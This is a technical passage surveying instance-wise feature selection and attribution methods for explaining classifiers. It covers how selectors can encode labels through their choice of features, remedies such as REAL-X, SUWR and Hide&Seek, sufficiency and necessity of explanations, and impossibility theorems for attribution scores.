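Ellinson and colleagues stress that this is an existence result. The selector may never learn the code in training, in which case the switch feature stays in the explanation. With other codes, the selector may omit the switch feature more often than the stated rate. In the café example, the two lists of drinks differ, so the selector could use the strategy from the decision-tree lemma and omit the temperature every day. In Ellinson and colleagues' simulations, INVASE missed an evenly split switch feature about half the time.

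### A general definition of encoding

These proofs describe particular codes. Puli and colleagues gave a definition that covers all of them. An explanation tells its reader the values of the selected features, and also that the method chose those features and not others. Let $E_v$ be 1 if the method selects the set $v$ and 0 if it selects anything else. The explanation is encoding if, for some selections and values $a$ that occur with positive probability,

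$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a.$$

In words, the output still depends on whether the method chose $v$, even after the reader knows the values in $v$. Puli and colleagues showed that this happens only if those values leave some doubt about whether the method would choose $v$, and learning that it did changes the probability of the output.

A method that shows the same features for every input fails the first condition, so it never encodes. A method that picks between two features at random fails the second, so it doesn't encode either. Neither method is necessarily good, because the absence of encoding guarantees only that a reader can take the shown values at face value.

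The definition covers three types of encoding. In position-based encoding, the location of the selected feature reveals the answer. For example, a method for distinguishing bacterial pneumonia from a cold could select the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it is not. The single-pixel digits are another example.

In prediction-based encoding, a method selects features whose values happen to suggest the right answer. For example, given the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great," a method can use the whole sentence to predict that the reviewer disliked the film, then select only the word "terrible". This word describes the reviewer's day, but on its own it suggests a bad review more strongly than "not great" does.

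The remaining type, marginal encoding, occurs when an explanation omits a switch feature and shows only the features that the switch made relevant. For example, an explanation might show a cardiac image but omit the abnormal troponin result that made the image relevant.

Encoding can also arise without joint training. Puli and colleagues constructed a small model with an attention mechanism, which assigns a weight to each part of the input when combining them. An explanation consisting of the part with the highest weight omits the model's switch feature, even though no separate selector is involved.

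### Three bits

In a small example, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fair coin flips recorded as 0 or 1. If $c = 1$, the output $y$ copies $a$ with probability 0.9 and is the opposite of $a$ otherwise. If $c = 0$, $y$ copies $b$ in the same way. The explanation shows only the bit that $y$ copies, so it never shows $c$, the switch feature that determines which bit that is.

Suppose the explanation shows $a = 1$. The probability that $y = 1$ depends on how much the reader infers from the choice of $a$:

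| What the reader knows | Probability that $y = 1$ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| $a = 1$ | 0.7 |
| $a = 1$, and the method chose to show $a$ | 0.9 |
| $a = 1$, and the method chose to show $b$ | 0.5 |

The 0.7 is an average over inputs with $a = 1$. Half of them have $c = 1$, which gives a probability of 0.9, and the other half have $c = 0$, where $y$ copies $b$ and the probability is 0.5. The last two rows differ, so the explanation is encoding.

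The same gap appears in accuracy. Guessing that $y$ equals $a$ for every input is right 70% of the time, which is the best anyone can do from the value of $a$ alone. Guessing that $y$ equals the bit in the explanation is right 90% of the time, the same as with all three bits. The extra 20 percentage points come from the method's choice of which bit to show.

An ordinary accuracy test can miss this. If the test uses only inputs for which the method shows $a$, guessing $y = a$ is right 90% of the time, even for a predictor that ignores the method's choice of feature. The difference appears in the predicted probabilities. A predictor that assigns $y = a$ a probability of 0.7 when the true probability is 0.9 has an average loss of 0.64 bits, compared with 0.47 bits for one that assigns 0.9.

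The selection fails the formal goal of instance-wise selection, because $p(y \mid x_S)$ is 0.7 and $p(y \mid x)$ is 0.9. Joint training hides this failure because the predictor learns the probability of $y$ given both the selected values and the mask, and that probability is 0.9. Selecting both the copied bit and $c$ would meet the goal. But $c$ alone gives no information about $y$, so a method that ranked the bits one at a time would put it last.

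### Whether an information bottleneck prevents encoding

Methods such as VIBI penalise the information that an explanation carries, but the theory suggests that this penalty would not remove a hidden code for the answer, because such a code is extremely compact. Naming one of ten equally common digits takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, and a yes-or-no answer takes one. This conclusion about the penalty is a deduction from proofs, not an experimental finding.

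The relevant theorem comes from Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*. It concerns any representation $T$ of an input $X$ whose label $Y$ is an exact function of $X$. Because $T$ cannot carry more information about the label than about the input,

$$I(T;Y) - \beta I(T;X) \;\leq\; (1-\beta)\,I(T;Y) \;\leq\; (1-\beta)\,H(Y)$$

for every $\beta$ from 0 to 1, where $H(Y)$ is the information needed to name the label. A bare copy of the label reaches this limit, since it has exactly $H(Y)$ bits of information about both the label and the input. It is therefore an optimal representation at every one of those penalty weights. If the label is almost but not exactly a function of the input, the same result holds approximately.

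A mask can act as such a copy. Suppose ten pixels at the edge of a digit image are always black, and the selector shows a different one for each digit. If the predictor can tell a black pixel from a hidden one, the masked image carries 3.3 bits, all about the class. A selection that shows part of a pen stroke also carries information about the handwriting, which the objective penalizes. For any $\beta$ strictly between 0 and 1, this code scores better on the objective than a pen-stroke selection that predicts equally well. For $\beta$ above 1, the best representation carries no information. Adjusting the penalty weight therefore cannot remove the code and keep the informative pixels.

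The penalties that selection methods use in practice lead to a similar conclusion because they don't depend on what the selected features reveal, as the film-review example showed for VIBI. If VIBI's prior treats all 784 pixels alike, the penalty for choosing any one pixel with certainty is $\log_2 784 \approx 9.6$ bits. Under the sparse prior for text, with a ten-sentence document and a target of 10%, the penalty for keeping one sentence with certainty and dropping the rest is about 4.7 bits, whether the sentence contains the evidence or only signals the answer by its position.

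Kolchinsky and colleagues studied the hidden layers of classifiers, not feature selectors, so extending their result to masks is an inference. The extension does not apply in the same way to information bottleneck attribution, which keeps the original network fixed and so has no second network that could learn a code. However, that method fits its noise to a chosen class, and explanations for a chosen class leak information in a different way.

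### Explanations computed for a chosen class

Many attribution methods score features by how much they support one class, such as a diagnosis of diabetes. SHAP and LIME do this, as does Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to highlight regions of an image. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) call these methods class-dependent because the scores for the same input change with the class. They prove that the highest-scoring features can make the chosen class look more likely than it is.

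The leak occurs because features that lower the probability of the chosen class receive low scores, so an explanation made of the top features leaves them out. In one example, a patient whose discharge note reads "denies chest pain" has a 55% chance of returning to hospital. Without the word "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%.

The effect is largest when the method uses the true label. Suppose two independent clues each point to the correct answer 80% of the time, and the two possible answers are equally common. The best possible guess from both clues is right 80% of the time, because the clues cancel out when they disagree. Suppose an attribution method is then given the true answer and shows only the clue that best supports it. The shown clue is wrong only if both clues are wrong, which happens 4% of the time, so guessing from it is right 96% of the time, compared with at most 80%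 for the whole input. The average loss also falls, from 0.54 to 0.40 bits, if the predictor assigns 80% probability to the answer that the shown clue points to.

Using the model's predicted class instead of the true label removes this average advantage. *Don't be fooled* proves that no method without access to the true label can beat the whole input on average, as long as the score uses only the shown values. The explanation can still be overconfident for particular inputs. If a model puts a patient's risk of death at 52%, the highlighted parts of the notes may contain only evidence for death. A clinician starting a shift would then miss the evidence against it, which might have changed the treatment.

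To fix this, the same paper proposes distribution-aware methods, which score features by how close they keep the probabilities of all classes to their values given the full input. It introduces two based on Shapley values, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, and also places REAL-X in this group. The scores no longer separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, so a lender that has to state the reasons for a refusal would need to work out separately which features counted against the applicant. Distribution-aware methods can also still allow encoding, as REAL-X does.

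### REAL-X: a predictor trained on random masks

Jethani and colleagues designed REAL-X to stop the predictor from learning the selector's code. The predictor trains on masks that keep or hide each feature by the flip of a fair coin, regardless of the input:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(0.5)}\big[\log q_\theta(y \mid x_r, r)\big].$$

A random mask says nothing about the answer, so the predictor has no code to learn. With enough data and capacity, it learns the true probability $p(y \mid x_r)$ for every subset of features. The selector then trains against this predictor, with the usual price for each feature:

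$$\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_\phi(s \mid x)}\big[\log q_\theta(y \mid x_s, s) - \lambda |s|\big].$$

The predictor never trains on the selector's masks. It can train before the selector or at the same time, and Jethani and colleagues found that both approaches worked similarly. They trained the selector with REBAR, which reduces noise in the gradient by comparing each yes-or-no choice with a soft version of it.

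In the loan example, this makes the earlier code useless. A predictor given only the loan amount returns the average estimate of 0.35, regardless of what the selector encoded by choosing that feature.

This protection makes the predictor's task harder. Ellinson and colleagues point out that one network has to predict well from all $2^d$ possible subsets of $d$ features. Coin-flip masks also rarely produce small selections. For a 784-pixel image, a random mask keeps 392 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so the predictor is unlikely to see anything close to a 30-pixel selection in training. Jethani and colleagues also report a slightly higher false discovery rate, which they attribute to having to predict from random selections.

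Errors in the predictor can make encoding possible again. Puli and colleagues give an example with two features that determine the output and two that are noise. Suppose the predictor wrongly returns "yes" when given only the first noise feature and "no" when given only the second. A selector can then get a perfect score by selecting whichever noise feature produces the right answer.

### Encoding under a limit on size

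Even with a perfect predictor, the best selection can encode if it has to be small. In the three-bit example, a predictor that uses only the shown values has an average loss of 0.64 bits given the copied bit and 1 bit given $c$. If the method may show only one bit, the copied bit is the best choice, and that explanation encodes. Puli and colleagues proved that a selection with the highest possible score under a perfect predictor never encodes, but a limit on size can make that score unattainable.

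The researchers tested REAL-X under such a limit, allowing it to select only one feature when a complete explanation needed two. Each input in the simulated data had five features. One was a switch that determined whether the output depended on the first or the second feature, and the other two were noise. On at least 80% of the inputs, REAL-X selected the feature that the output depended on and omitted the switch, as in marginal encoding. Poor training cannot explain this result, because the researchers searched all the permitted selections for the one with the best score.

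The image test used images made of four patches. Two patches showed a colour, and the other two each showed a cat or a dog. The colour determined which animal patch supplied the label. When limited to one patch, REAL-X chose the animal patch that supplied the label and left out the colour in every image in the dataset.

A penalty per feature can have the same effect as a fixed limit. In the three-bit example, selecting $c$ along with the copied bit reduces the loss by 0.17 bits, so REAL-X would leave $c$ out if the penalty were higher than that. In the loan table, the best selection for the applicant with high debt and no missed payments also leaves out the payment record. REAL-X's predictor would return 0.65 for that selection instead of the correct 0.6, but the selector would still choose it. Training the predictor separately therefore keeps it from using the code, but does not guarantee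 that the selection contains no code.

### Choosing features without looking at the rest

A selector can encode only because it sees features that it then hides. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, built a selector that never hides a feature it has seen. They defined two kinds of leakage. Label leakage occurs if knowing that the selector chose a set of features changes the probability of the label, given the values in that set. Feature leakage occurs if the same knowledge changes the probability of the hidden values, again given the values in the set.

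Both can be complete even when the output is just the sum of two independent bits. A selector could show the first bit for (1, 1), the second bit for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and nothing for (0, 0). Each input gets a different explanation, so a reader who knows the scheme can recover both bits and their sum. The selector shows an average of only three-quarters of a bit per input.

Oosterhuis and colleagues proved that a selector has neither kind of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends on the selected values alone:

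$$\Pr(S \mid x, y) = \Pr(S \mid x_S).$$

Changing a hidden value must therefore leave the probability of the selection unchanged. The three-bit explanation fails this test because it shows $a$ when $a = 1$ and $c = 1$, but shows $b$ if the hidden bit $c$ changes to 0.

This condition is stricter than the absence of encoding. For example, a method that chooses between two features according to a hidden noise feature has feature leakage, because its choice reveals something about the noise, but it does not encode, because the noise is irrelevant to the output.

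Sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR) meets the condition. It starts with every feature hidden. At each step, it uses the values shown so far to decide whether to stop and, if not, what to show next. It cannot hide a feature again once it has shown it, so every value that influenced a choice remains in the final explanation.

In the three-bit example, SUWR can begin by showing $c$. It then shows $a$ if $c = 1$ and $b$ if $c = 0$. The explanation includes the switch feature $c$ because its value determines which feature is shown next. In simulations with a switch feature, Oosterhuis and colleagues found that SUWR consistently learned to select it first. The order of selection also shows how the prediction changed as features were revealed.

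The main drawback of SUWR is that it must make its first choice before observing any feature values. It therefore uses the same probabilities for every input at that step, and whatever it picks stays in the explanation even if it turns out to be uninformative. The restriction is more severe for very small selections. If the method must show exactly one feature and all combinations of feature values are possible, leakage-free selection cannot depend on the input at all. In that setting, the one-feature explanations that REAL-X had to produce could avoid leakage only if they were no longer instance-wise.

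SUWR also calls the selector at each step, which becomes slow with many features. For images of clothing, the researchers reduced the number of steps by showing patches of nine pixels at a time. The guarantee covers SUWR's own prediction, which uses only the features shown. If someone trained SUWR to imitate another model, that model might still use different features.

To check whether earlier methods leak, Oosterhuis and colleagues used ten fair bits and the output

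$$y = (x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + x_5x_6 + x_7x_8 + x_9x_{10})^2.$$

There were only 1,024 possible inputs, few enough to closely approximate the lowest error that any leakage-free method could reach for a given average number of features. A method with a lower error must be leaking. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all had lower errors. TabNet, a network for tabular data that selects features as part of its own processing, predicted the output perfectly from two features, which is impossible from two values alone. SUWR's error was close to the limit but not below it.

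REAL-X's result may seem surprising because its predictor uses only the values of the selected bits and ignores what the choice of bits might reveal. A likely explanation is prediction-based encoding. The selector has access to all ten bits, so it can choose the few whose values happen to give the prediction closest to the right answer.

### Hide&Seek: replacing hidden values with random ones

Hide&Seek keeps the joint training but tries to stop the predictor from using zeros to detect which features the selector hid. Ellinson and colleagues replace each hidden value with one drawn at random from that feature's distribution instead of with zero. In the café example, the predictor might receive 12°C or 27°C for a warm day whose temperature is hidden, and it could not distinguish the replacement from a real reading.

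The method also avoids yes-or-no choices during training. The selector gives each feature a weight $m_j$ between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives a blend of the real value and the random one:

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1 - m_j)\,\hat{x}_j.$$

The blend changes smoothly with the weight, so gradients can flow through the whole system. After training, a feature counts as selected if its weight is above 0.5. In a typical run with 10,000 training samples and 10,000 test samples, Hide&Seek took 5 seconds, REAL-X took 76 seconds, and INVASE took 79 minutes.

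A strong sparsity penalty early in training can trap the networks in a poor solution, so the penalty grows over time. At epoch $t$ of $T$ it is

$$\lambda_t = \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^2 \lambda_{\max}.$$

Halfway through training, the penalty is only a quarter of its final value, so the networks can first learn to predict and then learn which features they don't need.

Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible in an idealised version of their method, where every weight is exactly 0 or 1 and the replacement values come from their distribution given the selected features. The altered input would then have the same distribution as real inputs, so the predictor would have nothing unusual to detect. The practical method meets neither condition. It draws each replacement separately, so it can produce combinations that never occur in real data, such as high sales of hot chocolate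 on a hot day. To exploit these, the predictor would have to learn how the features normally occur together, which is much harder than recognising a zero. The method's partial weights also let through part of an unselected feature's signal, as the soft masks of L2X and VIBI do.

The idealised argument also has a gap, because it treats the selection as fixed even though the selection depends on the input. Suppose one feature is a fair coin flip unrelated to a yes-or-no output. The selector could keep the flip when it matches the output and replace it with a new one otherwise. The predictor would then receive a flip that matches the output 75% of the time, although the original flip matches it only half the time. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge this dependence when they discuss another way of drawing replacements, but not for the idealised version. Their tests measured how often the method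 selected a known switch feature, and they found no sign of leakage, even when the features were strongly correlated.

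## Why features sufficient for prediction may not be the features the model used

A selection can be free of encoding and predict the output perfectly, yet include a feature the model never uses. This happens when that feature duplicates one the model does use. A selection can also include one feature the model relies on but omit another that matters just as much. This happens when either feature alone can determine the output.

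### Duplicated features

Suppose $X_1$ is a fair coin flip, $X_2$ is always an exact copy of it, and the model returns $Y = X_1$ without reading $X_2$. Both features have one bit of mutual information with the output. Conditional mutual information measures what a feature adds for someone who already knows another one, and here it is zero in both directions:

$$I(X_1;Y) = I(X_2;Y) = 1, \qquad I(X_1;Y \mid X_2) = I(X_2;Y \mid X_1) = 0.$$

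A method that selects $X_2$ for every input meets the formal goal exactly, and its selection can't encode anything because it never varies. More data of the same kind would not help, because a model that returned $X_2$ instead would produce the same output on every input that occurs. No score based on those inputs and outputs can distinguish the two models, but an intervention can. If we set $X_1$ to 1 and $X_2$ to 0, a combination absent from the data, the model returns 1, which shows that it uses $X_1$.

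Real features are rarely exact copies of one another, but a selection method can also choose an imperfect proxy over the features a model uses. Suppose a model approves a loan when the applicant passes at least two of three checks, and each applicant has an independent 50% chance of passing each check. The file also contains a clerk's summary grade, which the model ignores. The grade agrees with the model's decision 95% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the checks. Suppose also that the method must select the same features for every applicant, so its selection cannot encode the decision.

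| Features shown | Mutual information with the decision |
|---|---|
| One check | 0.19 bits |
| Two checks | 0.50 bits |
| Summary grade | 0.71 bits |
| Three checks | 1.00 bit |

The best selection is the grade when the limit is one feature, and the grade and one check when the limit is two. The three checks are the best selection only when the limit allows all three.

When two features are similar, chance in training can determine which one a model uses. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a credit model with two correlated inputs, income and debt-to-income ratio. When a lender retrains the model with different random seeds, SHAP may rank income first about half the time and the ratio first the other half. The paper proves that, for strongly correlated features, no ranking can at once reflect each trained model, stay the same after retraining and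 put every feature in order. In its survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

Their theorem concerns rankings for a whole model, but the same difficulty applies to single predictions. If retraining moves a model from one copy of a feature to the other, a faithful explanation has to change too. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over many retrained models and reporting ties. These averages and ties describe what the models have in common, which is less useful to an applicant whom one model refused.

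### Sufficient but not necessary

Now let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent fair coin flips, and let the model return 1 if either of them is 1. For the input (1, 1), each feature is sufficient by itself to guarantee an output of 1, but neither is necessary, because changing just one to 0 leaves the output at 1. Testing one feature at a time would therefore suggest that the model uses neither. You have to change both to see that it depends on them.

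Which features are sufficient or necessary differs for other inputs to the same model. At (1, 0), $x_1$ is both sufficient and necessary. At (0, 0), both features are needed to guarantee the output, and changing either one flips it.

In the toy loan model, missed payments and high debt are likewise each sufficient for a refusal. If an applicant with both receives a notice that lists only debt and then pays it off, the estimate stays at 0.7 and the bank refuses again.

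Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, define both properties for a single prediction and argue that either one alone can miss important features. Let $f_S(x)$ be the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep their values and the others vary, and let $f_\emptyset$ be its average when all of them vary. In Bharti and colleagues' definitions, with $\bar S$ for the features outside $S$, a set is

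$$\epsilon\text{-sufficient if } |f_S(x) - f(x)| \le \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon\text{-necessary if } |f_{\bar S}(x) - f_\emptyset| \le \epsilon.$$

A sufficient set preserves the prediction when everything else is hidden. Hiding a necessary set reduces the prediction to the average, which is 0.75 in the either-or model. At (1, 1), hiding either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so for any tolerance $\epsilon$ below 0.25 the smallest necessary set contains both features, while the smallest sufficient sets contain one each.

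What the reader knows also affects whether one sufficient cause is a satisfactory explanation. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) discusses a forest fire that follows both a lightning strike and a dropped match. Either one explains the fire to someone who knows that each was enough to start it, but lightning alone doesn't explain it to someone who thinks the fire may have needed both. Loan applicants are usually in the second person's position because they don't know the model's rule.

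### Three kinds of sufficient reason

A sufficient reason is a set of features that determines a model's prediction. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes three versions by what happens to the features outside the set. Here, $c(x)$ is the class the model predicts for $x$.

- A *baseline* sufficient reason keeps the class when the hidden features take fixed stand-in values $z$: $c(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = c(x)$.
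- A *probabilistic* sufficient reason keeps it with high probability when the hidden features come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$: $\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}[c(z) = c(x) \mid z_S = x_S] \ge 1 - \delta$.
- A *robust* sufficient reason keeps it for every possible setting of the hidden features within a chosen distance of $x$, including settings that an adversary picks to change the class.

The choice matters for duplicated features. The table lists the smallest sufficient reasons for the input (1, 1), with $\delta$ below 0.25.

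| Hidden features | Model that reads only $X_1$ of two copies | Either-or model |
|---|---|---|
| Set to 0 | $X_1$ | $X_1$ or $X_2$ |
| Drawn from the data | $X_1$ or $X_2$ | $X_1$ or $X_2$ |
| Varied adversarially over 0 and 1 | $X_1$ | $X_1$ or $X_2$ |

Setting the hidden feature to 0 identifies the copy the model uses, but the result depends on the stand-in value. With a stand-in of 1, the input never changes, so even an empty selection counts as sufficient. The robust version also depends on the chosen distance. If a patient's troponin is far above the abnormal threshold, small changes never bring it into the normal range, so a robust reason can leave out troponin, the switch feature.

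The baseline and robust versions distinguish the copies by running the model on an input where the copies differ, which never happens in the data. A simple rule can handle such an input, but a neural network may respond erratically to inputs unlike its training data. Bassan and colleagues warn that this can lead to wrong judgments about whether a set of features is sufficient. Distinguishing exact duplicates therefore requires inputs from outside the data, and the result depends on how the model behaves on inputs it was not trained to handle.

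The smallest sufficient reason is also hard to compute. For networks built from ReLU units, Bassan and colleagues proved that the baseline version of the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The other two versions are probably harder still, and even approximating the smallest size is intractable in general. They instead train a model to mark a subset of its own input features. The training runs the model again on the marked features and penalises both a changed prediction and a large subset. The subset then comes from the model itself, but the training still rewards sufficiency, so marking either feature in the either-or model would satisfy it.

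*Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) adds that an explanation should state which other variables it assumes nobody will interfere with. Suppose payroll calculates the monthly salary from the annual one, and a model uses only the monthly figure. The annual salary is *weakly* sufficient for the output, because setting it fixes the output as long as payroll does its usual calculation. It is not *directly* sufficient, because someone could change the monthly figure separately. An employee asking for a raise may want an explanation based on weak sufficiency, but someone auditing the model needs one based on direct sufficiency.

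### Measuring consistency and sufficiency

In practice, a selection may preserve the prediction for most inputs but not all. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, proposed two measures of how often it does so. For a selection, the explanation $e(x)$ consists of the chosen positions and their values. If $x'$ is another input drawn at random from those that occur in use, the measures are

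$$m^c(x) = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x') = e(x)\big), \qquad m^s(x) = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x) \mid x'_S = x_S\big).$$

Consistency, $m^c$, compares inputs that receive the same explanation, while sufficiency, $m^s$, compares all inputs that share the selected values, even if the method would select different features for some of them.

A gap between consistency and sufficiency can expose encoding. In a noise-free version of the earlier three-bit example, $y$ copies $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$, and the explanation shows only the copied bit. Every input explained by "$a = 1$" has output 1, so consistency is 1. But only three-quarters of all inputs with $a = 1$ have that output, so sufficiency is 0.75.

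Neither measure detects the failures in this section. An explanation that shows $X_2$ for the model that reads only $X_1$ scores a perfect 1 on both, and so does one that shows $x_1 = 1$ for the either-or model. A high score means that the explanation predicts the model's output across the inputs in use, but it does not establish which of several equally predictive features the model reads.

### How many sufficient explanations a prediction can have

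The either-or model has two smallest sufficient explanations for one input, and other models have many more. Suppose a model with ten yes-or-no features returns 1 when at least five of them are 1. If all ten are 1, any five guarantee the output and no four do, which gives 252 equally small explanations. Some pairs of them have no feature in common. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that one input with $n$ features can have

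$$\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$$

smallest sufficient reasons. For 20 features, that is 184,756.

Simple models have the same problem. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that even shallow trees, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, can have exponentially many sufficient reasons for one input. There can also be exponentially many smallest sufficient reasons, so keeping only those does not solve the problem. The paper suggests a more compact description, in which a feature is necessary if it belongs to every explanation of a given type and relevant if it belongs to at least one. In the ten-feature example, every feature is relevant and none is necessary.

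*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that L2X and INVASE return a single selection. When several selections score equally well, the training objective doesn't favor any of them, so the choice may depend on details such as the network's random starting weights. The SIS explainer returns several sets, but they cannot overlap. For the review "Tastes good, refreshing", it would find "Tastes" with "good" and then miss "Tastes" with "refreshing", because it has already used "Tastes". *Let Me Explain, Again* (Pilgrim, Bharti and colleagues, 2026) also studies how a single prediction can have several sufficient explanations.

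The ambiguity disappears if one fixed set must be sufficient for every input and all combinations of feature values are allowed. Such a set must contain every feature that can change the output, so there is only one smallest set. In the either-or model, it contains both features. But this set describes the whole model and doesn't explain each prediction separately.

### Selecting by conditional mutual information

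One proposed remedy is to select features for their causal effect on the model. Tan (2025), in *Causally-Informed Instance-Wise Feature Selection for Explaining Visual Classifiers*, argues that L2X and INVASE can pick features that merely correlate with the ones the model uses. Tan's method chooses $k$ features to maximise

$$I(X_S; Y \mid X_{\bar S}),$$

the information that the selected features add once all the others are known. For a fixed set of features, the chain rule of information theory rewrites this as

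$$I(X_S; Y \mid X_{\bar S}) = I(X; Y) - I(X_{\bar S}; Y).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the selection, so Tan's method selects the features whose removal leaves the least information about the output. In this sense it selects for necessity, whereas L2X selects for sufficiency, choosing the features that carry the most information about the output by themselves.

Tan's objective helps with the loan checks because the clerk's grade adds nothing once the three checks are known, whereas each check adds 0.14 bits to what the other features provide. With a limit of one feature, it selects a check, while L2X's objective selects the grade.

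An objective that scores features by the information they add given the other features can miss a feature the model uses when the data contain an exact copy of it. Suppose a model returns the score $10X_1 + X_3$, where $X_2$ is an unused copy of $X_1$ and $X_3$ is an independent coin flip. Given the other features, $X_1$ adds no information because $X_2$ already reveals it, while $X_3$ adds one bit. The best single feature under this objective is therefore $X_3$, although changing $X_1$ moves the score ten times as far.

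The causal interpretation rests on a step that fails in such cases. Tan starts from a measure called information flow, which sets the unselected features by intervention, varies the selected ones, and measures how much the output responds. A proposition then equates this with conditional mutual information. Its proof assumes

$$p(x_S \mid do(x_{\bar S})) = p(x_S \mid x_{\bar S}),$$

where $do$ marks values that someone sets by hand. The equation holds if the selected and unselected features are independent, as in Tan's causal diagram, where the only arrows run from the inputs to the output. With duplicated features, observing $X_2 = 1$ means that $X_1$ is certainly 1, but setting $X_2$ to 1 by hand leaves $X_1$ a fair coin flip. The next table gives the consequences, in bits, for a model that returns $X_1$ when $X_2$ matches it with varying frequency.

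| How often $X_2$ equals $X_1$ | $I(X_2;Y)$, the unused feature | $I(X_1;Y \mid X_2)$, the used feature | Information flow from $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

As the features become more alike, conditional mutual information falls to zero, but information flow from $X_1$ stays at one bit because the model always depends completely on $X_1$. The independence assumption is unrealistic for the image classifiers that Tan's method targets. Neighbouring parts of an image are strongly correlated, because a pen stroke or a wheel extends across many pixels.

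The experiments don't settle the matter either. Tan measured post-hoc accuracy, the share of images for which the classifier gives the same answer on the selected patches as on the whole image. For distinguishing the digits 3 and 8 from four patches, Tan's method scored 95.1%, compared with 94.5% for INVASE and 94.0% for L2X. For birds and trucks with 20% of the pixels, it scored 60.8%, compared with 58.2% for INVASE and 51.3% for L2X. These scores measure how often the selection is enough to reproduce the prediction, not whether it contains the features with the greatest causal effect. None of the experiments compared selections with a known set of causes.

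### Impossibility theorems for attribution scores

Methods that score every feature face a related limit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a user can infer from such scores how the output would respond to a change in one feature near the current input. Its theorems cover methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

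Completeness can mislead even when a model has only one feature. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the current input is 1. One model returns $x$. Another rises from 0 to 2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 1 as $x$ reaches 1. Both return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current input, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in each case. But a small increase from $x = 0.9$ raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, and the same holds arbitrarily close to 1. Because the score depends on the distant baseline, it doesn't show how the output changes near the current input.

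The general proof likewise keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the function farther away to give the score any desired value. The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest. The class of possible models must also include the altered functions, which are piecewise linear outside that neighbourhood. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

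Under these assumptions, any rule that uses only the scores to decide between two kinds of local behaviour satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of ruling it out when it is absent. Each is taken for the model on which it is lowest. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. A score of zero does not guarantee that the model ignores a feature.

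This is a worst-case result, so a trained model might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They used attribution methods to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

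Several cases escape the theorem. Common attribution methods recover the behaviour of a linear model correctly, and gradients answer questions about infinitesimally small changes. Running the model repeatedly also works. If the output cannot change faster than $L$ times the change in a feature, Bilodeau and colleagues give a test with $n$ runs that never raises a false alarm and detects a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$ with probability

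$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs detect the change 92% of the time. The number of runs needed for the same test grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, and is roughly 20,000 for ten features.

The theorem applies to selecting the features with the highest SHAP scores, since the selection contains no more information than the scores. It does not apply to L2X, INVASE or REAL-X, which have no scores that must add up to the output. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) comes closer to these methods because it includes anchors, rules that give a region of inputs where the prediction usually stays the same. Dasgupta and colleagues treat a selection of words as such a rule. The 2025 paper calls an explanation informative if it rules out some model that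 the predictions alone would allow. It proves that if one anchor, SHAP, gradient or counterfactual explanation is completely uninformative for a class of models, any number of such explanations is too, so explaining more inputs can't make up for a class of models that is too flexible.

### When predictive sufficiency recovers the right features

Some conditions do guarantee that the smallest predictive selection contains the features responsible for the output. Suppose the output is an exact function of the input, the features are independent, and every combination of their values can occur. Learning the selected values then gives no information about the hidden ones, so observing the selected values and setting them by hand lead to the same probabilities for the output:

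$$p(y \mid x_S) = p(y \mid do(x_S)).$$

If the selection also satisfies $p(y \mid x_S) = p(y \mid x)$, the output stays the same whatever values the hidden features take.

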